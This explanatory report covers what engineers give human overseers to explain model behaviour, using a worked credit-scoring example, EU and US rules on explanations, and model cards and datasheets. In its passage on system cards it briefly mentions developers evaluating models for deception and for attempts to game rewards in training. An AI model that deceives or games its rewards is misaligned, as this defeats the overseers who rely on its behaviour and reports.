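# Explanations of Model Behaviour for Oversight: What Engineers Provide and Whether It Helps Reviewers

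## Who oversees a deployed model, and what an explanation is for

An explanation of an AI model describes how the model behaves or why it gave a particular output. Banks, hospitals and employers use models to score loan applications, flag scans and rank job candidates. Most people responsible for those decisions did not build the model and could not read its code, so they depend on what its engineers provide, such as a chart of the inputs that mattered, a list of reasons for a refusal, or a description of the training data. Any stored document, record or display of this kind is an explanation artefact.

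Engineers make explanation artefacts for several purposes, including debugging and oversight. Oversight means people monitoring an AI system and intervening to prevent or reduce harm. An explanation used for oversight has to do more than satisfy curiosity, because the reader must be able to act on it.

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences. Only about 11% formally defined what explainability was meant to achieve. Working definitions are enough for most purposes, and they are easier to understand when applied to a model that a reader can check by hand.

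### A small credit model

Imagine a lender whose model estimates the risk, in percent, that an applicant will fail to repay. The model has three features, the usual name for input variables:

f = 8 + 4D + 8M + 2A + 4DM

D is 1 if the applicant has high debt, M is 1 if the applicant has missed two payments, and A is 1 if the account is young. Each is 0 otherwise. The last term adds 4 points only when the applicant has both high debt and missed payments. The lender refuses anyone who scores 20 or more. One applicant meets all three conditions, scores 8 + 4 + 8 + 2 + 4 = 26, and is refused.

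Three yes-or-no features allow only eight kinds of applicant:

| High debt | Two missed payments | Young account | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 8 | accept |
| no | no | yes | 10 | accept |
| yes | no | no | 12 | accept |
| yes | no | yes | 14 | accept |
| no | yes | no | 16 | accept |
| no | yes | yes | 18 | accept |
| yes | yes | no | 24 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 26 | refuse |

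This table is a global explanation, which is an account of the model's behaviour over many cases. Here it covers every possible case. The lender refuses exactly those applicants who have both high debt and two missed payments. Account age moves the score by 2 points but never changes the decision. A local explanation is an account of one output, such as the score of 26.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow a model's own calculation. The credit model is fully interpretable, but a large neural network is not fully interpretable, so its engineers use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after training. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where feasible, but note that large language models have no known interpretable design, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools.

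An explanation produced by a separate method can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation matches what the model computed. Suppose the lender's letter gives the refused applicant's new account as the reason for the refusal. The applicant might believe this, but the score with an older account would have been 24, which is still a refusal, so the letter is unfaithful. A faithful letter would cite the debt and the missed payments.

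A faithful explanation can still describe a bad decision, and that is much of its value to someone checking the decision. If the lender's records show two missed payments that never happened, a faithful letter cites those payments, which exposes the error. Correcting the record lowers the score to 14, and the lender accepts the application.

Faithfulness is also not enough by itself. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of an image map that correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist had already found, but contains no information about risk factors or what to do next.

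### Three layers of oversight

A reader's job determines what they can do after reading an explanation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity aimed at reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It measures effectiveness by how far oversight lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so a person's presence alone does not count as success. It divides oversight into at least three layers, each with its own people and powers.

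In real-time oversight, a case reviewer checks individual outputs and can halt, change or override them before they do harm. The paper's example is a radiologist who corrects an error in an AI-written report on one patient. At the lender, the case reviewer is a credit officer looking at the score of 26. The officer cannot change the weights in the formula but needs to know whether this refusal is a mistake. A useful local explanation directs attention to something the officer can check, such as the payment record.

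Those weights fall under systemic oversight, which deals with behaviour across many cases. Gaube and colleagues include developers and system designers at this level, who watch for drift (a decline in performance as conditions change) and recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. A bank would add expert validators, who work independently of the developers to test whether a model is fit for its use. Overseers at this level can have the power to take the model out of service. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions.

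The systemic question is whether the model behaves sensibly overall and, if not, which part is at fault. Suppose accepted applicants with missed payments but no other mark default at 25%, where the model predicted 16%. The validator would want to know whether the 8 points for missed payments are out of date. Repayment figures cannot test the 4-point term for debt and missed payments together, because it applies only to applicants the lender refuses, who therefore leave no repayment record. A validator can find a fault in that term only by examining the model itself, a global explanation of it, or data from outside the lender's own loans.

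Compliance oversight enforces regulatory and contractual obligations, typically through a compliance officer. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. They describe this layer as real-time monitoring, but their example relies on accumulated reports, so the power to enforce a rule seems to define the layer better than its speed does. Auditors, who may work inside or outside the organisation, check a model and its controls against rules or claims, and they need much the same material. They ask whether the lender has met a particular requirement and what record proves it. For example, they may ask whether the letter gave the applicant the true reasons, or whether account age acts as a stand-in for the applicant's own age. The legal duties behind such questions vary by country and sector.

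One person can hold several of these roles. People in different roles also have to share information. A credit officer who finds three misrecorded payments in a week can correct those cases, but only someone at the systemic layer can repair the data feed, so the officer has to report the pattern.

Gaube and colleagues divide the work of each layer into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds when the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention needs a person with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the time available. Explanations mostly affect monitoring. For example, a credit officer may understand why a refusal is wrong and still let it stand because the employer rewards fast processing. Gaube and colleagues also warn that explainability does not guarantee understanding or reliable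 intervention. Experiments on reviewers can test this.

A job title does not determine what a person will understand. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) objected to earlier schemes that sorted readers into groups such as model "consumers", a label that fits both a doctor and the doctor's patient. It proposed describing a reader's knowledge separately from the reader's needs. Knowledge can be formal (theory), instrumental (the use of tools) or personal (experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. A credit officer with twenty years' experience may know no statistics but still recognise a missed payment caused by a bank's own system failure. A new data scientist may understand the statistics but not recognise that kind of error. Both might need to check the same credit refusal, but the same chart will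 not help them equally.

### Six types of explanation and their readers

The layers sort explanations by who acts on them, whereas the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sorts them by content. Its guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, is called *Explaining decisions made with AI* and distinguishes six types in the chapter *What goes into an explanation?* The ICO was thinking mainly of the person affected by a decision, and it leaves the choice of type to context. The readers in the table below are therefore inferred by applying the ICO's stated purposes to the lender; the ICO did not assign them.

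| Type | What it covers | Readers who most need it | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | Applicant, case reviewer | High debt and two missed payments together led to refusal |
| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review | Applicant, auditor | The team that reviews refusals, and how long a review takes |
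| Data | The data behind this decision, and the data used for training and testing | Applicant, case reviewer, validator | The source and date of the missed-payment record |
| Fairness | Steps against bias, and whether the person received equal treatment | Applicant, compliance officer, auditor | The outcome for a similar applicant of another ethnicity |
| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | Validator, auditor, case reviewer | Predicted and actual default rates among accepted applicants |
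| Impact | Effects on the person and on society | Applicant before applying, compliance officer | The consequences of a refusal, and the plan for monitoring wider effects |

Each type of explanation has an outcome-based form, which clarifies one decision, and a process-based form, which demonstrates that the organisation designed and ran the system responsibly. The distinction matters to engineers because software for explaining models supplies only a small part of what these explanations need. A chart of influential features, delivered alone, leaves most of the types unsupported. The ICO's *Documentation* matches working records to the types they support. Records of the tools used to extract explanations support the rationale and responsibility types, while records of data collection support the data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact types.

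According to the ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, the organisation that controls the personal data is primarily responsible for ensuring that the system can produce an appropriate explanation, even if it bought the model from a vendor.

The guidance dates from May 2020, as Hackston (2021) noted in *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’ guidance*. The ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, though the regulator's *Artificial intelligence* page still lists it as detailed guidance. Burges Salmon's briefing *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) describes regulations, due in force on 12 May 2026, that require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The law firm expected the code to be published that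 year, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described it as forthcoming. The six types remain usable as practical advice, but the text around them is likely to change.

### Who has received explanations in practice

For some years the main readers of explanations were the people who built the models. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the other thirty or so described how their organisations used such tools. The most common technique was feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in an output. The most common readers were machine-learning engineers checking a model before release.

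There were exceptions. One financial organisation gave feature attributions to loan officers, and an insurer gave them to risk analysts. But explanations seldom reached end users or the people affected by the decisions. Interviewees gave three reasons, some of which hold up better today than others. Some explanations took too long to compute for live use, and some could expose private training data. Explanations also often clashed with domain experts' beliefs, sometimes because the model had picked up a correlation with no causal basis, so organisations preferred to have engineers resolve the conflict first.

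In Gaube and colleagues' terms, explanations mostly served the developers at the systemic layer. Yet none of the interviewees had deployed a global technique. Engineers were judging whole models from explanations of individual outputs, which works only if someone picks the right outputs.

More recent evidence suggests a wider audience, although it cannot establish a trend. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 users of post-hoc methods about a recent project and allowed several answers to each question. Of these respondents, 61.8% intended their explanations for machine-learning specialists, 50% for experts in other fields, and 29.4% for non-experts. Only 8.8% named regulatory compliance as a goal. Since 70.6% of the respondents worked in academia, these figures describe research projects more than deployed systems.

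In the same survey, 14.7% of respondents said they had not checked whether their explanations were correct, but expected them to be because they matched expectations. Another 8.8% had not checked and were unsure. The first answer is more worrying for oversight, because an explanation that agrees with what everyone already believes is the least likely to expose a fault.

Evidence from industry suggests that practitioners now put effort into fitting explanations to their readers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, found that companies have been adopting interpretability toolkits in daily work since 2023, and that practitioners increasingly customise standard methods to highlight the features their stakeholders care about. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports interviews with finance practitioners. One, who worked on credit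 scoring, described building a "translation layer" by hand, sorting the relationships in technical charts into linear, inverse and complex because business staff could not use the charts. Another used language models to put Shapley values, a common form of feature attribution, into plainer words.

Translation of this kind is probably unavoidable, but it can make an explanation unfaithful even if the original was faithful. In the credit model, high debt adds 4 points for an applicant with a clean payment record and 8 points for one with two missed payments. A business unit told only that more debt means more risk has been told something true, but it can't know from this that the model counts the same debt twice as heavily for applicants with two missed payments.

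## What laws and supervisors require an explanation to contain

How much an explanation may leave out depends partly on who receives it. European Union law sets separate duties towards the organisations that use a model, the authorities that supervise it and the people its decisions affect. In the United States, applicants who are refused credit have a legal right to reasons, while banks' model validators work under guidance that supervisors do not enforce. A lender operating in both places would need several different explanations for the same refusal.

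### Organisations and case reviewers in the EU

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies most of its explanation duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, exam marking and the assessment of a person's creditworthiness, so the lender's model falls under it. An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. A tool that reads medical scans would often be high-risk for this reason.

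The lender's model would remain high-risk even if a credit officer approved every refusal. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, classification depends only on a system's intended purpose, and human oversight is a condition of compliance. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks without materially influencing a decision, but a score that determines who gets a loan could hardly qualify.

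The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Both definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both a provider and a deployer.

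Article 13 sets out what the provider owes the deployer. Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must come with instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. Among other things, the instructions must cover:

- the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy and the circumstances that could change it
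- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups and specifications for the input data
- the human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs.

At the lender, the instructions would tell the credit officer what the score measures and the level at which the lender refuses applicants. They should also say that the lender cannot use its repayment records to test the 4-point term for debt and missed payments together, a limitation the officer could not discover from the screen.

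Article 13 is less specific about explanations of individual outputs. The instructions must, "where applicable", describe the system's capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output and help deployers interpret that output. The article does not prescribe feature attribution or any other technique. The general transparency requirement still applies, so a provider that ships no explanation tool must make the output interpretable some other way, and an attribution chart alone may not be enough.

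Article 14 turns from documents to people. The provider must deliver the system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation so that they can detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output
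- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a stop button or similar procedure.

The first three abilities roughly correspond to what Gaube and colleagues call monitoring, and the last two to what they call intervention. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

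The reference to automation bias is unusual because it covers people who understand a system but still overrely on it, meaning they accept its output when it is wrong. But Article 14 sets no measure of success, such as the share of mistaken refusals a credit officer should catch. A provider could supply a clear explanation, a warning about bias and an override button without learning whether they help officers detect more errors.

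### Authorities that check the system

Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies, both to national authorities and to notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some products before sale. Annex IV of the Act lists the minimum contents.

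Much of Annex IV requires a global explanation. The provider must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its parameters. The provider must also document the origin and selection of training data and the validation and testing procedures, and include dated and signed test reports. The documentation must also assess the oversight measures that Article 14 requires, including the technical means of helping deployers interpret outputs.

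The lender's full formula belongs in this file, along with the reasons for each term. An authority could ask why the model uses account age when it never changes a decision, and what evidence supports the extra 4 points. A letter to an applicant would not need that level of detail.

Smaller firms may provide the Annex IV information in simplified form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, extended this option from small and medium-sized enterprises to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". Firms using this option must fill in a form that the Commission will create, and notified bodies must accept it. According to the same regulation, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that involve notified bodies. A credit provider therefore assesses its own compliance, and an outside authority might not read the documentation unless it later decides to investigate.

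### When the EU duties apply, and whether Article 86 moved

Articles 11, 13 and 14 do not bind providers yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The legislators said they postponed the articles because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that would apply them were late.

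Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that introduces its model in 2027 and makes no significant design changes could keep using it without meeting these duties. For systems intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The Commission can also limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to Annex I products where a product law already gives equivalent protection.

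Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of output from an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

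The system's role depends on the lender's procedure as well as on the model. The lender would have to say whether a score of 20 triggers refusal automatically or an officer weighs it with other evidence. Software that calculates feature attributions cannot provide this information. The main elements of the decision would be the high debt and the missed payments.

The formal application date of Article 86 is still 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113 keeps that date as the general date of application and postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also describes the deferral as limited to Chapter III, and the *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives the August date.

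The right in Article 86 may have no practical effect until December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. In a presentation to member states, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission likewise concluded that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect, because no system would yet count as high-risk. The presentation concerned the proposal, but the adopted text postpones the same three sections. The Commission's reading does not bind the courts, and an applicant could argue that Annex III is enough to identify the relevant systems. The Commission's argument seems stronger, since Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed in Annex III.

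The exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) refers to the whole regulation, so on its wording an unchanged private system from before December 2027 would also remain outside Article 86.

### The 10-euro phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right it grants, so applicants refused credit by a fully automated decision will probably still rely mainly on the GDPR.

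The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what the phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient, and its decision became final. The company disclosed nothing further. CK asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce the decision, but the council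 refused, saying that the company had already met its obligation.

CK then challenged the council before the Administrative Court in Vienna. There it emerged that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Besides lacking detail, the company's explanation appeared to describe a different result from the one that led to her being refused the contract.

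The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company should disclose. The expert said it should disclose at least CK's personal data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and the six months after hers, so that CK could check this information.

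For the invented lender, the equivalent would be the applicant's debt, payment and account records, the formula, the points each condition added, and the cut-offs for "high" debt and a "young" account. A person with this information could recalculate the score of 26. The other applicants' scores would help show whether the lender used that formula.

The Court of Justice held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). The company must explain the model even if it is complex, and the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used.

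Under paragraph 62, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The lender could write that without the two missed payments, the score would have been 14 and the lender would have accepted the application. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which change in the inputs would have changed the decision. The lender should probably also list the data it used, because that statement alone would not reveal that the score also depended on account age.

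The word "actually" makes faithfulness part of the legal test, so a short, clear explanation can still fail if it describes something other than the real process. The Court also addressed the contradiction in CK's case. If the company had never given her the profile it produced for the phone operator, she could demand it. The company would also have to explain why that profile's result differed from the one she had received, because that explanation would count as information about the logic involved.

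CK is less able to verify the explanation herself. The GDPR gives her access to her own data so that she can check its accuracy, but the Court did not adopt the expert's list as a general minimum. If a company believes the required information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the allegedly protected information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with this case-by-case test.

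An engineer therefore has to prepare both a short explanation for the applicant and a complete record that a court can use to check it. The published formula is not an adequate explanation to send to CK, but a court-appointed expert may need it.

The judgment concerns the GDPR right as it applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a case reviewer's involvement can affect whether the right applies. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A lender therefore cannot safely assume that a brief human approval removes the duty to explain. Where an officer makes a substantial judgement of their own, Article 86 of the AI Act should eventually cover some of the decisions that the GDPR right does not. Kowalski reported in August 2026 that the European Parliament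 was still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR.

### Reasons for refused applicants in the United States

In the United States, the most concrete duty to explain a credit model comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation covers "adverse actions", such as refusing credit, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. A lender that uses a model for any of these must be able to give reasons.

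The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, quoted the rule's main requirement in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The statement of reasons must be specific and indicate the principal reasons for the action. A lender may not simply cite its internal policy or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A true statement such as "Your score was 26 and our limit is 20" would therefore not meet the requirement.

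Regulation B asks for less than the EU judgment in other respects. The CFPB's official interpretation requires the principal reasons but sets no fixed number, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender also doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against someone. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the official example that a notice may say "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The invented lender could cite the amount of debt and the missed payments without describing how they interact or what would have changed the result. Choosing the principal reasons is harder when a model has hundreds of features, and lenders often use feature attribution to do it.

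CFPB Circular 2022-03 had explained how the rule applied to credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03 addressed the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms. It barred lenders from relying on a listed reason that did not accurately identify why they had refused someone, or on one so broad that it obscured the real reason.

The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific principal reasons, and the official interpretation separately requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Lenders no longer have the agency's express statement of how it applied these requirements to AI. A lender that ticked "new account" for the applicant with a score of 26 would still have a compliance problem, because account age did not decide the outcome.

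### What bank supervisors expect of validators

US banks also have to examine models to protect themselves. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced their main guidance on the subject, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

Its central idea is "effective challenge", a critical analysis of a model's risk by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to remain objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get appropriate changes made. A validator who understands the credit formula but cannot persuade the lender to revise it does not meet this description.

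The guidance covers explanations as part of assessing a model's conceptual soundness, which includes its design, assumptions and data. When evaluating the theory behind a model is impractical, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may work better. It does not specify which measures to use or how accurate they must be. A bank that buys a model may not receive its code or data, but the guidance still recommends that the bank understand the model's design and performance.

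The agencies say that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for those systems under their own risk management.

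As part of the replacement, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded its handbook on model risk in a notice titled *Model Risk Management* (2026). The handbook had updated the 2011 guidance to cover AI and had defined explainability by how well bank staff reasonably understood a system's processes and outcomes. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

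### Trading explainability for performance

Supervisors elsewhere also have rules that assume a bank understands its model, and these are hard to apply when nobody fully understands the model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed guidance from authorities in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple of the documents mentioned explainability explicitly. The rest implied it by requiring banks, for example, to document a model's logic or to have independent staff validate the model.

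The paper argues that such provisions would be hard to meet with complex AI models. Explanation techniques only partly help because they can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. Yet very strict requirements could prevent banks from using models that manage risk or serve customers better. The paper therefore proposes that supervisors may need to accept less explainability in exchange for better performance, provided that banks assess the risks properly and adopt adequate safeguards.

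The safeguards depend on the use. For models that calculate the capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict complex AI to certain kinds of risk and exposure. They could also impose an output floor, which stops the calculated capital from falling too far below the figure from a standard method. This limits the damage from an error that no one has explained. The paper also calls for supervisors to train their own staff to evaluate AI.

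International guidance for insurance supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, offers more options. An insurer could use a complex model only to challenge a simpler one, require the model to refer unfamiliar cases to a person, or add controls on the model's data. The guidance also suggests human oversight where an insurer cannot reach the desired level of explainability. This is a limited safeguard, because a person overseeing an unexplained output needs another way to tell whether it is wrong, such as independent evidence about the case.

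The proposal to accept performance figures in place of explanations is reasonable where a bank can measure performance well. It is riskier where a decision prevents the bank from finding out whether it was wrong, as the invented lender's refusals do. That lender has no repayment records for the 4-point term, so it has no performance figure to offer instead of explaining the term.

A supervisor may decide to tolerate an opaque model because it predicts defaults well, but a lender cannot use that argument against a refused applicant. Neither Regulation B nor the GDPR contains an exception for accuracy. A bank could therefore satisfy its prudential supervisor and still be unable to use the model lawfully to refuse individual applicants.

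The table sets out the position in December 2026.

| Duty or guidance | Recipient | Content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | Instructions covering purpose, accuracy, risks, limits, oversight measures and interpretation of outputs | Binding from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Case reviewers and other overseers | A system that enables them to understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop it, and to remain aware of automation bias | Binding from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems |
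| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | National authorities and notified bodies | Technical documentation of logic, design choices, data, testing and oversight | Binding from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by a decision using an Annex III system, except critical infrastructure | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applicable since 2 August 2026, but without practical effect until 2 December 2027 on the Commission's reasoning |
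| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Person subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied, in concise and intelligible form | Binding now |
| Regulation B | Credit applicant or customer facing an adverse action | Specific and accurate principal reasons | Binding now; the CFPB has withdrawn two explanatory circulars |
| SR 26-2 | Banks and their validators | Effective challenge, with interpretability measures as one option | Guidance that supervisors do not enforce; excludes generative and agentic AI |

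## Explaining the model as a whole: documentation and overall behaviour

Engineers were already documenting whole models before Annex IV of the AI Act listed what to record, but in a much shorter format called a model card. A model card is a structured document covering a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), with a smile detector and a toxic-comment classifier as examples.

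An engineer can write some parts of a model card from memory, such as the purpose and the contact details. The parts on performance and overall behaviour need analysis, and the usual methods can mislead when features are related, as debt and missed payments probably are.

### A model card for the lender

The table shows a model card filled in for the credit model. Mitchell and colleagues did not assign fields to particular reviewers, so the last column is specific to this example.

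| Field | Entry at the lender | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version, date, formula, owner and contact | Auditor: is the lender running the version that validators approved? |
| Purpose | Accepting or refusing personal loans; not setting interest rates | Compliance officer: may another team use the score? |
| Training data | Repayment records of accepted applicants only; source of the 4-point term | Validator: does the evidence cover the people the model now scores? |
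| Performance by subgroup | Predicted and actual default rates by age band, with numbers of applicants | Validator: does the model need recalibrating or restricting for a group? |
| Limits | No repayment data on applicants with both high debt and missed payments | Case reviewer: which refusals need the closest check? |
| Conditions of use | An officer confirms the payment record before every refusal | Auditor: did the lender follow its own conditions? |

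The purpose field matters most when someone wants to reuse a model. Suppose the lender's marketing team proposes to set interest rates from the same score. Account age never changes whether the lender accepts an applicant, but it would change the rate, since someone who scores 10 would pay more than someone who scores 8. A validator who approved the model for deciding whom to accept may have had little reason to examine that 2-point difference. The compliance officer can see from the card that setting rates is a new use and ask for a new validation.

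The data field should also give the source of the 4-point term. The lender's own repayment records could not have produced it, so it must come from expert judgement or someone else's data. A validator would test the two differently.

Documentation has a separate field for performance by subgroup because an average can hide a serious failure. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. The highest error rate among the three systems was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy would not have known which groups the systems misclassified most often.

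Limits and conditions of use are the fields most useful to a case reviewer, but documenting them does not ensure that anyone follows them. *Policy Cards* (2025) criticises existing formats for describing how developers trained and tested a system without formalising the rules it must follow in use, and proposes making those rules machine-readable. The lender's software could block a refusal until an officer had confirmed the payment record, which would be more reliable than a written instruction.

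A card also describes the system as a whole. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) points out that a card may mention limitations in prose but does not represent the system's reasoning about a particular case. An officer who wants to know why one applicant scored 26 needs a local explanation.

### Datasheets and system cards

Dataset documentation covers the records a model learned from. Gebru and colleagues proposed the best-known format in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which they first circulated in 2018. The format is a list of questions about why someone created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Later "data cards" serve a similar purpose.

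For the lender, a datasheet would explain what counts as a missed payment. One bank might report a payment as missed after a day and another after a month. A reviewer could not learn this from a model card that only names the data source, or from any analysis of the formula. Documenting the dataset separately also makes sense because several models can use it. If the lender discovers that a system failure at one bank created false records of missed payments, the datasheet's owner can warn every team that used those records.

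System cards describe a deployed product, which may include filters, instructions and tools around the model. Developers of large general models publish them at release. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed documents for five such models and found large differences in emphasis. OpenAI's document on GPT-5 gave the most space to safety evaluations, including tests by outside groups and evaluations of biological risk and deception. Anthropic's document on Claude 4.5 covered the risks of autonomous agents and attempts to game rewards in training. Meta's document on Llama 4 emphasised the model's environmental footprint and fine-tuning.

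A developer's documentation for a general model helps a reviewer decide whether the model is safe enough to build on. It is much less useful for deciding whether the model is good at a specific job, since the developer cannot test every job. A lender that uses a general model to summarise loan applications would still have to measure how often the summaries leave out a debt, and should report the result in its own model card.

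### How complete the documents are

Many models have almost no documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, had a model card. The median length across 1,247,149 cards was 238 words.

Most of those models may never have had a serious user, so the models that people download are a better test. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, took 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and ran an automatic tool that turns a model's page into a machine-readable inventory. On average, the inventories were only 19.5% complete in the model-card category. About 39% named a dataset, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% included a safety-risk assessment. Models with some kinds of documentation tended to have others too. Of the models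 with both a research paper and a named dataset, 49% gave limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither.

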